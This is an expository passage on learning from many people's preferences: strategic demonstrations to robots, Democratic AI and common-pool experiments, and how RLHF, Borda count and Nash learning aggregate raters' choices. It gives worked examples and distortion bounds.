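To get complete honesty, there has to be a smallest possible cost of lying. Assume that each step of the task gives a whole-number reward between 0 and M, and that the task has T steps. A person's honest demonstration is the one that earns her the most. Any worse demonstration earns at least 1 less, so it costs her at least w. The robot's work will give her between 0 and T × M, so lying can't gain her more than T × M. She therefore has no reason to lie if

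w > T × M.

Fickinger and colleagues give the condition as w > M, which is correct for a task with one step but not for longer tasks. Suppose M = 1, T = 10 and w = 5. If a person loses one point of her own reward by lying, the weighted loss is 5, but the lie could raise the robot's total from 0 to 10, so it would be worthwhile even though w > M. Using the average reward per step doesn't help, because the smallest weighted loss from lying then falls to w/T.

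The guarantee requires a much larger w when the task is long. With 40 steps and rewards of up to 10, w has to be above 400. If w came only from repetition, a person would have to do the task more than 400 times for each time the robot did it, and the robot would save her very little work. The requirement is this high because it covers the worst case, in which a small change in one demonstration can completely change what the robot does. A robot that averages demonstrations responds gradually to such changes, which is why Ben is nearly honest at w = 10.

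The argument also doesn't cover ties. If two routes are equally good for a person, she can pick the one that will influence the robot more without losing any reward. She will still demonstrate a route she likes best, but which one she picks may depend on what the others do. Near ties cause a similar problem when rewards aren't whole numbers, because she may then lose very little reward by lying.

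In the grid world, the person who had been exaggerating became honest once w was above about 100, and the total reward from the robot's behaviour rose significantly. This threshold isn't comparable with T × M, because the calculation weighs her reward against the squared distance from her target features rather than against the reward she gets from the robot.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have avoided its problem if it had learned from people's work accounts instead of anonymous ones. It is plausible that fewer people would have posted racist messages under their own names at work. But fear of an employer would also stop people from expressing some views they hold. A consequence makes people honest only if it comes from the thing the robot is trying to learn about. What happens to Ben's own garden bed meets this condition, but a threat from his employer might not.

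A large w also discourages teaching. In the paperclip game described earlier, a person helped the robot by giving up a little reward to send a clearer signal. When w is large, people act almost as they would alone, so they stop sending helpful signals as well as misleading ones.

### How many preferences invite manipulation

A small election shows how much a moderate cost can help. Three people vote on three options. The option with the most votes wins, and the robot breaks ties at random. A voter values the options, from best to worst, at a, b and c, which add up to 1.

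Lying can help her only if the other two voters split between her second and third choices. Voting for her favourite then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average. Voting for her second choice makes it win, which is worth b, so she should lie if b is greater than 1/3.

Now suppose that she votes by taking an option for herself, with w = 1. Voting honestly is worth a + 1/3, and voting for her second choice is worth 2b. She should lie only if 2b is greater than a + 1/3. These are the results for three possible voters when the others split in this way:

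| Values of the three options | Announcing: honest / lying | Demonstrating: honest / lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | **0.33** / 0.30 | **0.93** / 0.60 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.33 / **0.40** | **0.83** / 0.80 |
| 0.45, 0.43, 0.12 | 0.33 / **0.43** | 0.78 / **0.86** |

All possible sets of values form a triangle. According to Fickinger and colleagues, voters whose values fall in one third of it can gain by lying when they only announce a choice, compared with one ninth when they demonstrate it. We can check both fractions from the two conditions. The condition for announcements, b above 1/3, holds in three smaller triangles that each cover a ninth of the total area, or a third in total. The condition for demonstrations holds in six smaller triangles that each cover 1/54, or a ninth in total.

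In the first paper, Fickinger and colleagues instead give one ninth as the share of values that voters can manipulate by announcing but not by demonstrating. The correct figure is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. Most of the voters who could gain by lying when they only announced a choice can no longer do so when they demonstrate it.

These shares are calculated as if every set of values were equally likely, and they include any voter who would gain by lying in at least one situation. If the other two voters voted at random, they would split between her second and third choices only two times in nine.

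### Why favourites are not enough

Honest demonstrations solve only part of the robot's problem. Fickinger and colleagues show this with a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In their version, the people know exactly how much they value each of the M options, and only the robot has to learn. In each round, the robot either chooses an option itself or lets one person choose. It sees which option she takes, but not how much she values it.

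With a single person who always takes the best option, one observation is enough. The robot can copy her from then on and lose nothing. With two people, this can fail:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | **0.8** | 0.6 |

Option 2 has the highest total, but neither Ann nor Ben ever takes it. A robot that watches them and then commits to one of their favourites loses 0.2 in every later round, however long it watched. Ann and Ben would reveal more if they made mistakes. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, Ann would take option 2 about 35% of the time and option 3 only 23% of the time, so a robot that knew β could work out that she considers option 2 a good compromise.

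Fickinger and colleagues also show how repetition encourages honest choices. Suppose each person chooses several times and the robot then chooses once. If a person's favourite is worth 0.5 and her next choice 0.4, she loses at least 0.1 with every dishonest choice, while the robot's single choice can't be worth more than 0.5 to her. So she has no reason to lie more than five times. If the robot counts only the option that each person took most often, eleven rounds are enough to ensure that this is her real favourite. This assumes that the others don't change their choices in response to hers, and more rounds would be needed if the robot acted more than once.

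To learn about more than favourites, the robot can refuse to give a person the same thing twice. The mechanism in both papers works like this:

1. In each of M rounds, every person gets a turn to choose an option.
2. The robot carries out her choice only if she hasn't chosen that option before. In round t, a new choice adds 1/t to the option's score, so a favourite gets 1 point, a second choice 1/2, and so on.
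3. After each round there is a small chance that the robot stops and picks any option at random. Over all M rounds, this happens half the time.
4. If it never stops early, it draws an option with probability proportional to its score.

A person who values rewards more the sooner they come will choose options in order of preference, because repeating a choice earns her nothing. Ranking options honestly also gives the ones she likes a better chance in the final draw. The incentive is weaker at the bottom of the list, because choosing an option that is worth nothing to her brings no reward and could make the robot select it. She would do better to repeat an earlier choice.

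Rankings still don't show how strongly people feel. If Ann's values were 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and Ben's were 0, 0.1 and 0.9, their rankings would be the same as before, but option 2 would total only 0.2 and be the worst choice. Any procedure that uses only rankings must therefore make mistakes in some cases.

Distortion measures how bad these mistakes can be. It is the highest possible value, over all the rewards people could have, of

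(best possible total reward) / (expected total reward from the procedure).

A distortion of 1 would mean that the procedure always finds the best option. Fickinger and colleagues bound their mechanism's distortion by O(√(M log M)), where M is the number of options, so for large M the distortion is at most a constant times √(M log M). With 100 options, √(M log M) is about 21.

Choosing completely at random has a distortion of M, or 100 here, because everyone might want the same option and get it only one time in 100. Choosing the option with the most first-place votes can be far worse. Suppose 99 options have almost equal numbers of supporters, and the winner's supporters value it at barely more than 0.01. Everyone else values their favourite at just over 0.5 and the hundredth option at just under 0.5. The hundredth option gets no votes, but its total value is nearly 5,000 times the winner's.

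A mechanism with a good worst-case guarantee can still do poorly in an ordinary case. In the example with Ann and Ben, if both give their full rankings, the mechanism selects option 2 about 30% of the time and earns an expected total of 0.661. Copying either person's favourite earns 0.6, choosing at random earns 0.667, and option 2, the best option, earns 0.8. The guarantee also depends on each person's rewards adding up to 1. If Ben's were ten times as large as Ann's, the robot could lose much more.

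### What people do when they train an AI system

Later work has mostly moved from robots to language models. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) surveys several methods for people who report their preferences strategically. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) considers assistants that take instructions from several people at once, and warns that an assistant trained to serve a single user may side with whoever sounds most assertive. If so, a person could exaggerate with almost no effort by changing her tone.

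This later theory does not appear to have led to an experiment in which several people with conflicting wishes teach the same robot. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which each person trained an AI system alone. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, both get nothing.

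Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five studies in which people changed their behaviour to train an AI system. In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers. About half of them knew that their answers would train an AI system they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers, which gave them $3 or less, than the other participants did, but about as many of the fair ones. A second experiment found the same effect in people who expected that only others would meet the AI system.

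People will therefore pay to influence what an AI system learns, even for someone else's benefit. But they paid very little in the first experiment. The researchers paid each participant 5% of her earnings from one of the 24 rounds, chosen at random, so rejecting a $3 offer cost her less than one cent on average. That corresponds to a very small w, and Fickinger and colleagues would also expect people to change their behaviour when it costs so little. The experiment doesn't show whether they would still do so if each rejection cost them several dollars.

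The participants also had no rival to counter, whereas Ben filled his bed with flowers to cancel out what he knew Ann would show. People who reject unfair offers may be trying to show the AI system how they think it should behave, without considering what anyone else is teaching it. To test whether people exaggerate to counter each other, an experiment would need at least two people with different goals, a robot that learns from both, and a demonstration cost that varies between groups.

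## Dividing money among players by votes or by total gain

An AI system can also serve a group without estimating anyone's reward function. In two experiments at Google DeepMind, a system divided money among the players in groups of four, who could invest it for the group or keep it. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, trained the system on these virtual players, and then tested it on new people.

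A virtual player predicts what someone will do under a given way of dividing the money, but not what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants, so the researchers had to choose a measure of success themselves. The first experiment used votes, and the second used the total amount players took home.

### The investment game

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses a ten-round game for four players. In each round, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a referee divides it among the players. One player, called the head, receives 10 coins per round. The other three, called the tail, all receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

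The researchers compared their system with three simple rules:

- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share.
- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in.
- The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of her own coins that each player put in.

Suppose the tail players receive 4 coins each and put in all of them, while the head player puts in 5 of her 10. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins, and the rules divide it like this:

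| Rule | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 of every coin she puts in, so she earns more by letting others invest. Contributions fell over time when real people played under this rule. The libertarian rule gives everyone a reason to invest, but it preserves the initial inequality.

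The liberal egalitarian rule can discourage the head player from investing. In the example, she puts in 5 coins and gets 3.9 back. When the tail players have 4 coins each and invest them all, she loses by investing any amount. If they had 6 coins each, she would gain by investing everything. Real head players invested less under this rule when the others had less.

### Training on virtual players and virtual votes

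Training the system on real people would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues used virtual players, which they trained on pilot games with about 4,000 participants. Each virtual player is a network that takes in everyone's coins, contributions and payouts, stores information from earlier rounds, and gives a probability for each contribution it could make next.

The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of people's votes was their relative payout, which is what they got from the fund divided by the coins they started with. The researchers therefore assumed that a virtual player prefers referee A to referee B with probability

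P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the player's relative payouts under each referee, added up over ten rounds. This is the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1.4 and relative payout as the reward. The method therefore avoids assuming a reward function for how people invest, but not for how they vote.

That assumption affects what the system learns. One more coin raises the relative payout by 0.5 for a player who starts with 2 coins and by 0.1 for a player who starts with 10. When the two referees are almost equally good for everyone, maximising a referee's expected votes is close to maximising the sum of relative payouts, so a coin counts five times as much if it goes to the poorer player. When one referee is much better for a player, her vote is almost certain and paying her more gains almost no votes. If the differences are large for everyone, maximising a referee's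 votes is close to maximising the number of players who do better under it than under its rival.

The system is a network that computes each player's share of the fund from the current round's coins and contributions. It has no memory of earlier rounds. Koster and colleagues adjusted it 10,000 times to win more virtual votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, each time simulating 512 games under each rule. They chose that opponent because it had beaten a family of other rules in a tournament with virtual voters.

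### The rule that won the votes

Human participants played ten rounds with each of two referees and learned from experience how each divided the fund. They then voted on which referee would run four more paid rounds. Each referee's chance of running those rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference.

| Rival to the AI system's rule | Participants | Votes for the AI system's rule |
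|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on rational virtual players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The winning rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one because it rewards players for the fraction of their coins they invest, but it returns almost nothing to those who invest less than about half. It therefore favours poorer players who invest generously and penalises anyone, rich or poor, who relies on the others' investments.

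The new rule's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came from the more equal groups. It won 64.5% of votes when everyone had 10 coins and 54.5% when the tail players had 6 or 8. It won 47.4% when those players had 2 or 4, which was not reliably different from 50%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people prefer the new rule where inequality is greatest.

The fourth comparison tests whether the virtual players used in training needed to imitate people. Koster and colleagues trained another system on virtual players that tried to maximise their own earnings. With unequal groups, this system learned to pay mostly the tail players, who have three of the four votes. Real head players soon stopped investing, which left less for everyone. With equal groups, the two systems did about equally well. This is good evidence that modelling players as earnings-maximisers was wrong about people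 in unequal groups, though a model with more realistic errors might have done better.

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for up to an hour and earned £2 per vote. They adjusted payouts in response to contributions less than the system did, and gave too little to tail players who had invested most of their coins. Their training was much shorter than the system's, which included about five million simulated games under its own rule.

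### A common pool that can run out

In the investment game, players receive new coins every round whatever they did before. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a game in which a group can use up its resources. Four players share a pool that starts at 200 units. In each round, the system offers each player part of the pool, and the player decides how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever the players return grows by 40%, so the next pool is

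min(200, current pool − total offered + 1.4 × total returned).

The game lasts 40 rounds or until the pool is empty, and the players don't know the number of rounds. The system's objective is the total amount that all four players keep.

A screenshot in the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) shows how quickly the pool can shrink. The system offered all 200 units in the pool, 50 to each player. The players returned 14, 0, 0 and 28 units. These 42 units grew to 58.8, which became the next pool.

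If the system then divided the pool equally, each player would get 14.7. If it divided the pool in proportion to what each had returned, the players would get 19.6, 0, 0 and 39.2. The two who had returned nothing would be permanently excluded, because they would have nothing to return in later rounds.

To keep the pool full, the players have to return 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what they receive. The group can then keep about 57 units per round, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds. If they all keep everything in the first round, they get 200 units and the game ends. But under equal division, a player who keeps more gets all of the extra units, while the whole group shares the loss to the pool.

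The first experiment had 160 groups, with 40 for each way of dividing the pool. The mixed rule was halfway between equal and proportional division.

| Division | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players still receiving offers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| AI system | 65% | about 36% |

Players kept about 150% more in total under the AI system than under proportional division, the best of the other rules. The result was also more equal, with a Gini index just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The index was about 0.1 under equal and mixed division, but mainly because everyone got so little.

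The system was not trained to reduce inequality, and its objective doesn't require it to. A single player who received the whole pool could keep 57 units per round, the same total as four players sharing that amount. In simulations, however, lone players tended to return more than they needed to. Any growth above 200 units is lost, so this caution reduced the total. That may be one reason the system did better by keeping more people in the game. When the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the objective, simulated players ended up more equal but with less in total.

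### A simpler rule that players liked better

The AI system divided the pool fairly equally when it was large and favoured players who returned more when it was small. It often stopped making offers to players who returned little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. To check that the size of the pool mattered, Koster and colleagues gave the system false figures in simulated games. When they understated the pool by 90%, the system behaved much like the proportional rule.

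They then wrote a simpler rule that worked in a similar way. If the pool contains R units, player i receives

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (what i returned last round) / (what everyone returned last round),

with w = (R/200)²². The first part is an equal share and the second is a proportional one. The researchers tried many exponents with virtual players, and 22 gave the highest total. With such a high exponent, division is almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing last round gets about 4 units when the pool is at 180, 15 when it is at 190, and 50 when it is full. In simulations, letting people back in earlier worked less well because the offers were too small for them to contribute much.

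The second experiment compared this simple rule with the AI system and the proportional rule, using 40 groups for each. The simple rule and the AI system both produced higher totals than the proportional rule, with no significant difference between the two. The simple rule gave the most equal results.

In the third experiment, the researchers retrained the AI system on more data and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. The AI system now produced a higher total, but the simple rule again produced more equal results. Players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play with it again. These ratings may be partly due to the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but described only the aim of the AI system. Each group also rated only the one it had played with, so nobody compared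 the two directly.

A fourth experiment tested whether the AI system's success depended on players being inexperienced. Eighty groups each played three games in a row, half under the AI system and half under the proportional rule with a fuller explanation of how to sustain the pool. Totals rose from the first game to the third under the AI system and fell under the proportional rule.

### When votes and totals disagree

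The third experiment suggests that the method with the highest total may not be the one people like best. Votes record which scheme more people prefer, while the total records how much they receive. An invented example with five people shows how far apart the two can be:

| | Each of the first three people | Each of the other two | Votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | 12 | 2 | 3 | 40 |
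| Scheme B | 10 | 20 | 2 | 70 |

If each player votes for the scheme that pays them more, A wins by three votes to two, even though the first three gain only 2 each from A and the other two lose 18 each. Maximising the total selects B, but this method doesn't consider how the money is divided. A third scheme that gave 80 to one player and nothing to the rest would have a higher total than B, although four of the five would vote against it.

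Because B produces more, it could also make everyone better off than A. If the last two people each gave up 4.5, the first three could have 13 each and the last two would still have 15.5 each. This transfer would raise B's votes from two to five without changing the total, so it would help a system that maximises votes but not one that maximises the total.

The virtual votes in *Democratic AI* don't always follow the majority. Suppose the figures in the table are relative payouts. A would then get an expected 2.8 of the five votes. But if A gave the first three people 11 instead of 12, each of them would vote for A with a probability of 0.80, while the other two would almost certainly vote for B. A would then get an expected 2.4 votes and B 2.6, so a system trained on these votes would choose B.

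### Majorities and minorities

Scheme A illustrates the obvious objection to *Democratic AI* that a system trained to win votes can benefit the majority at the minority's expense. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but reply that it is less serious in their game because, as in real societies, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They add in DeepMind's summary of the work that they deliberately made the better-off players the minority.

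The system trained on rational players shows that the minority was also protected by its ability to withhold money. Head players could stop investing when the system paid them too little, which cost the majority money. A system therefore has a reason to treat a minority well if the minority has something the majority needs. This wouldn't protect a poor minority with little to withhold, and no group in the experiment had three rich players and one poor one.

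Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the system's objective, much as laws protect minority rights. This could work, but someone would have to decide which protections to add and how much weight to give them. One advantage Koster and colleagues claim for voting is that researchers don't have to choose the objective, but adding protections would give part of that choice back to researchers.

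*Democratic AI* is also a narrow form of democracy. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) argues that the method is essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review by many of the researchers who developed the method, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) concede that training on votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. In the original paper, Koster and colleagues describe the method as a way to design policies and say that elected representatives should still decide whether to adopt them.

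### How far virtual players can be trusted

A system trained on virtual players will work with people only if those players still behave like people under the new rule. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because designing a good rule requires good models of people, but training those models requires data from people playing under that rule, which can't be collected until the rule exists.

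The common-pool experiments provide the best evidence that imitation can work anyway. For all four ways of dividing the pool in the first experiment, simulated and real games had similar totals, levels of inequality, numbers of active players and times at which the pool ran out. Simulations with the virtual players also correctly predicted that the simple rule would do about as well as the AI system, although the players' training data included no games under that rule. This is a real test of prediction, but the simple rule blends equal and proportional division, and the training data included games under other blends of the two.

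The virtual players in the investment game were less accurate about votes. They gave the AI system's rule between 51% and 52% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, whereas real people gave it between 43.5% and 64.5%. The virtual players predicted the overall winner, but not how much its support depended on how equal the group was.

One remedy is to collect new data as the rule changes. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, started with an untrained system and repeated three steps:

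1. Groups of real people play two games under the current rule and vote for the game they preferred. The rule is the same both times, so only the players' own behaviour differs.
2. The researchers train virtual players on all the data so far, including the votes.
3. They improve the system by having it compete for virtual votes against a copy of itself.

The virtual players learn to vote directly from people's votes, so the researchers no longer have to assume that relative payout determines how people vote. After seven repetitions, the rule was similar to the one from *Democratic AI* but had taken only about a quarter as many games to train. It won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

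Balaguer and colleagues also found that virtual players' predictions became less accurate on later data. When predicting contributions in the fourth repetition, virtual players trained on the first two repetitions had about 23% higher error than those trained on all four, and those trained on the first three had about 14% higher error. People's behaviour had probably changed with the rule, but the virtual players trained on more repetitions also had more data to learn from, which may explain part of the difference.

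Small steps like these may not be enough when behaviour changes suddenly. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of telephones, which many more people bought once enough others had one. A network trained to imitate people before that point would have had no sign of the change in its data. Estimating people's rewards instead may not solve this, because those estimates can also fail in situations unlike those in the data. The review adds that people who know a system will learn from them may change how they play, as the gardeners did when they taught a robot.

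More recently, *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as virtual players on 250 similar investment games, with new participants and 40 new sets of rules. In its scoring, a simulation gets 0 if it is no better than a simple reference prediction and 100 if it is as close to the real results as another group of people would be. A language model with no description of the players scored −1. It scored 65.5 when its instructions described how strongly each player cuts contributions after others behave badly, based on records of earlier players.

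Adding every other trait the researchers could identify did not clearly improve predictions. Descriptions based on a different type of game helped in some cases, but in others they made predictions worse than using no description. A little information about behaviour can therefore improve predictions under new rules, but mainly when the new game resembles the old one. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the pool game to networks in which each person is also a local pool.

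### Payoffs in coins and payoffs in life

Success is simple to measure in the experiments because the researchers decide what players can earn. They can add up four players' coins without asking what the coins are worth to each player. Outside the laboratory, many things people want have no price, so a system again has to find a way to compare Ann's rewards with Ben's. Virtual players don't help with this comparison because they predict only what people do.

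Even in the laboratory, people may care about more than their own coins. The imitation can reproduce the effects of a concern for fairness, since it copies behaviour whatever the motive. But a system that maximises the total values fairness only when it affects how much people return. The players' ratings of the simple rule suggest that maximising the total leaves out something they cared about.

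Votes can reflect such concerns, an advantage over adding up coins. But in the investment games, people voted after trying both rules for ten rounds each, with at most £8 at stake. Voters can't usually try two tax systems before choosing between them, and the effects of a tax may take years to appear.

Koster and colleagues note that all participants in the common-pool study came from the UK and the USA, and that success in a simplified game doesn't guarantee success in more complex settings. Balaguer and colleagues say their method is suitable only where it is safe to collect data under an unfinished rule. In their game, a bad rule cost players a few coins, but a system still learning to divide welfare payments could leave people without enough to live on.

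## Many raters and users of one language model

A company that trains a chatbot faces the gardeners' problem on a much larger scale, because many people teach one system that many more will use. In RLHF, the players in the game are the raters and the language model. The raters pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and the model learns to score well on a reward function fitted to their choices.

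The standard human model here is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer x a score r(x) and predicts that a rater will pick x over y with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

This is the Boltzmann choice model with two options and β = 1. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

The formula gives each answer one score, regardless of who is choosing. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that even if this kind of model fits every individual, it may not fit the population. When raters disagree, the fitted scores must be a compromise between their preferences, but nobody has decided what kind of compromise it should be.

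### How pooled comparisons become an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if raters see every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores compromise between raters by ranking the answers by Borda count. This is a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

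When the model fits the data as well as possible, it correctly predicts each answer's total number of wins, even if it gets particular pairings wrong. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so ranking the answers by score also ranks them by actual wins.

One example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

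We can extend this example to compare three ways of choosing an answer. Suppose 60% of students have high incomes and 40% have low incomes, and they all pick whichever answer is worth more to them:

| Answer | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 60% |
| Full overview | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | **67%** |
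| Short overview | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 33% |
| Grant advice | 2 | 10 | **5.2** | 40% |

Essay tips beat every other answer by 60% to 40%, so they win under majority rule. Grant advice has the highest total value. The full overview has the highest Borda count, so the chatbot learns to give the overview.

The full overview wins only because raters also saw the short one, which everybody likes less than the full one. Without the short overview, essay tips would win 60% of their comparisons, the full overview 50% and grant advice 40%. The chatbot would then learn to give essay tips, even though no student's preferences had changed. So the result depends partly on which answers the company shows to raters.

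More data wouldn't show which answer has the highest total value, because these choices reveal only how people rank the answers, not how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always use such comparisons to rank answers by their average value.

Borda count ranks answers by average value when disagreement between raters is like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. It gets this ranking wrong when a few answers matter far more to some people than to others.

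A company can at least find out where this is happening. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested the models on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. The models attributed much more of the variation to hidden causes when trained on both halves together than when trained on either half alone.

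The researchers then gave the models prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model that estimated a range of scores for each answer did so for only 13% when the researchers used the low end of the range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66% compared with 68%. Using the low end is a useful safeguard against harmful answers, but it would make the chatbot in the student example even less likely to give grant advice, because students disagree most about that answer.

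### A mixture of answers that no rival beats

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model instead of giving each answer a score. The model takes two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. These probabilities define a game in which two players each choose an answer, and each player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers their answer to the other player's.

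The solution is a Nash equilibrium of this game, and it may be a mixture of several answers:

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′).

Here P(π over π′) is the average probability that a person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Since both players have the same options, the best mixture wins at least half the time on average against any rival.

A mixture is necessary when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the language model always gave the same answer, whichever it was, two thirds of people would prefer one of the others.

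If the model gives each answer a third of the time, no rival can do better. Against A, for instance, it wins with probability

1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/2.

The three terms cover the cases where it gives A, B and C. An answer compared with itself counts as half a win. The calculation for the other two answers works the same way.

A small change in the population shows how the Nash solution differs from using scores. If the first group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33%, A wins 50.5% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 49.5%. A language model trained to get the highest score will then always give A. The Nash solution barely changes, giving A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the Nash solution better reflects the variety of people's preferences.

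The method doesn't protect minorities in general, though. In the student example, essay tips beat everything else by 60% to 40%, so the Nash solution is to give essay tips every time. Their average value is 3.4, less than the 3.6 from Borda count. The method produces a mixture when no answer beats all the others, but otherwise it follows the majority.

Munos and colleagues train a language model this way by comparing its answer with one from a mixture of its current and original versions. The reward is the probability that people prefer the model's own answer. They tested this on summarising text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in a simpler version, in which the model competes only against itself, and developed a more stable method that also works on language models.

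### How much total value each method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare these methods by distortion, the ratio described earlier. It is the best possible total divided by the total a method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, with their own values but the same β as everyone else. Their main results are for a single prompt and unlimited comparisons.

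As in the bandit example, people's mistakes give limited information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose β = 5, and 20% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every answer then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The first answer has an average value of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the win rates don't show which answer it is.

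Those who love the special answer pick it more than 99% of the time, and they could hardly pick it more often if they cared even more. A strong preference therefore counts for too little in the win rates. Gölz and colleagues turn this into a limit. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

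Nash learning achieves exactly this limit. For RLHF, they proved that the distortion is at most the square of this number if the language model is free to give any answer:

| β | Nash learning, the best possible | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The true figure for RLHF may be below the upper limit. It is still always higher than the figure for Nash learning, and at least about twice as high when β is large. The guarantees get worse as raters become more reliable, because reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. In the student example, raters never made mistakes, so there is no guarantee.

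In practice, companies also keep the trained model close to the original one so that training for high scores doesn't erode its general abilities. Under this constraint, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee relative to the best model that is equally close to the original, while RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

An example adapted from their proof shows why. Suppose β = 10 and almost everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but two people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, which almost always wins. Because of those two people, B beats C slightly more often than A does, about 2.5 times in 10,000 compared with 2.2, so B gets a higher score than A. This matters if the original language model almost never gave C, because the trained model then has to choose between A and B. It chooses B, which is worth 500 times less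 than A on average.

The exponential result requires a large mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers the model can give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. The result is therefore a good reason to have raters compare answers the model is likely to give, but it isn't evidence that existing chatbots are hundreds of times worse than they could be.

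Some public rankings of language models have the same weakness. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site fits Bradley–Terry scores to their choices. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be about β times less useful on average than another model on the list. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns Gölz and colleagues because the ranking can depend heavily on which models people compare.

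All these bounds are about the average person, so a method can have low distortion and still leave one group with very little utility. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion for groups.

### Raters who misreport

Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. In the student example, high-income students want essay tips, but the full overview wins. They can change this by claiming to prefer the short overview to the full one. If more than 20% of all raters do so, the full overview wins less than 60% of its comparisons and essay tips come first. The lie works only if many people tell it, because a single rater among thousands would make almost no difference.

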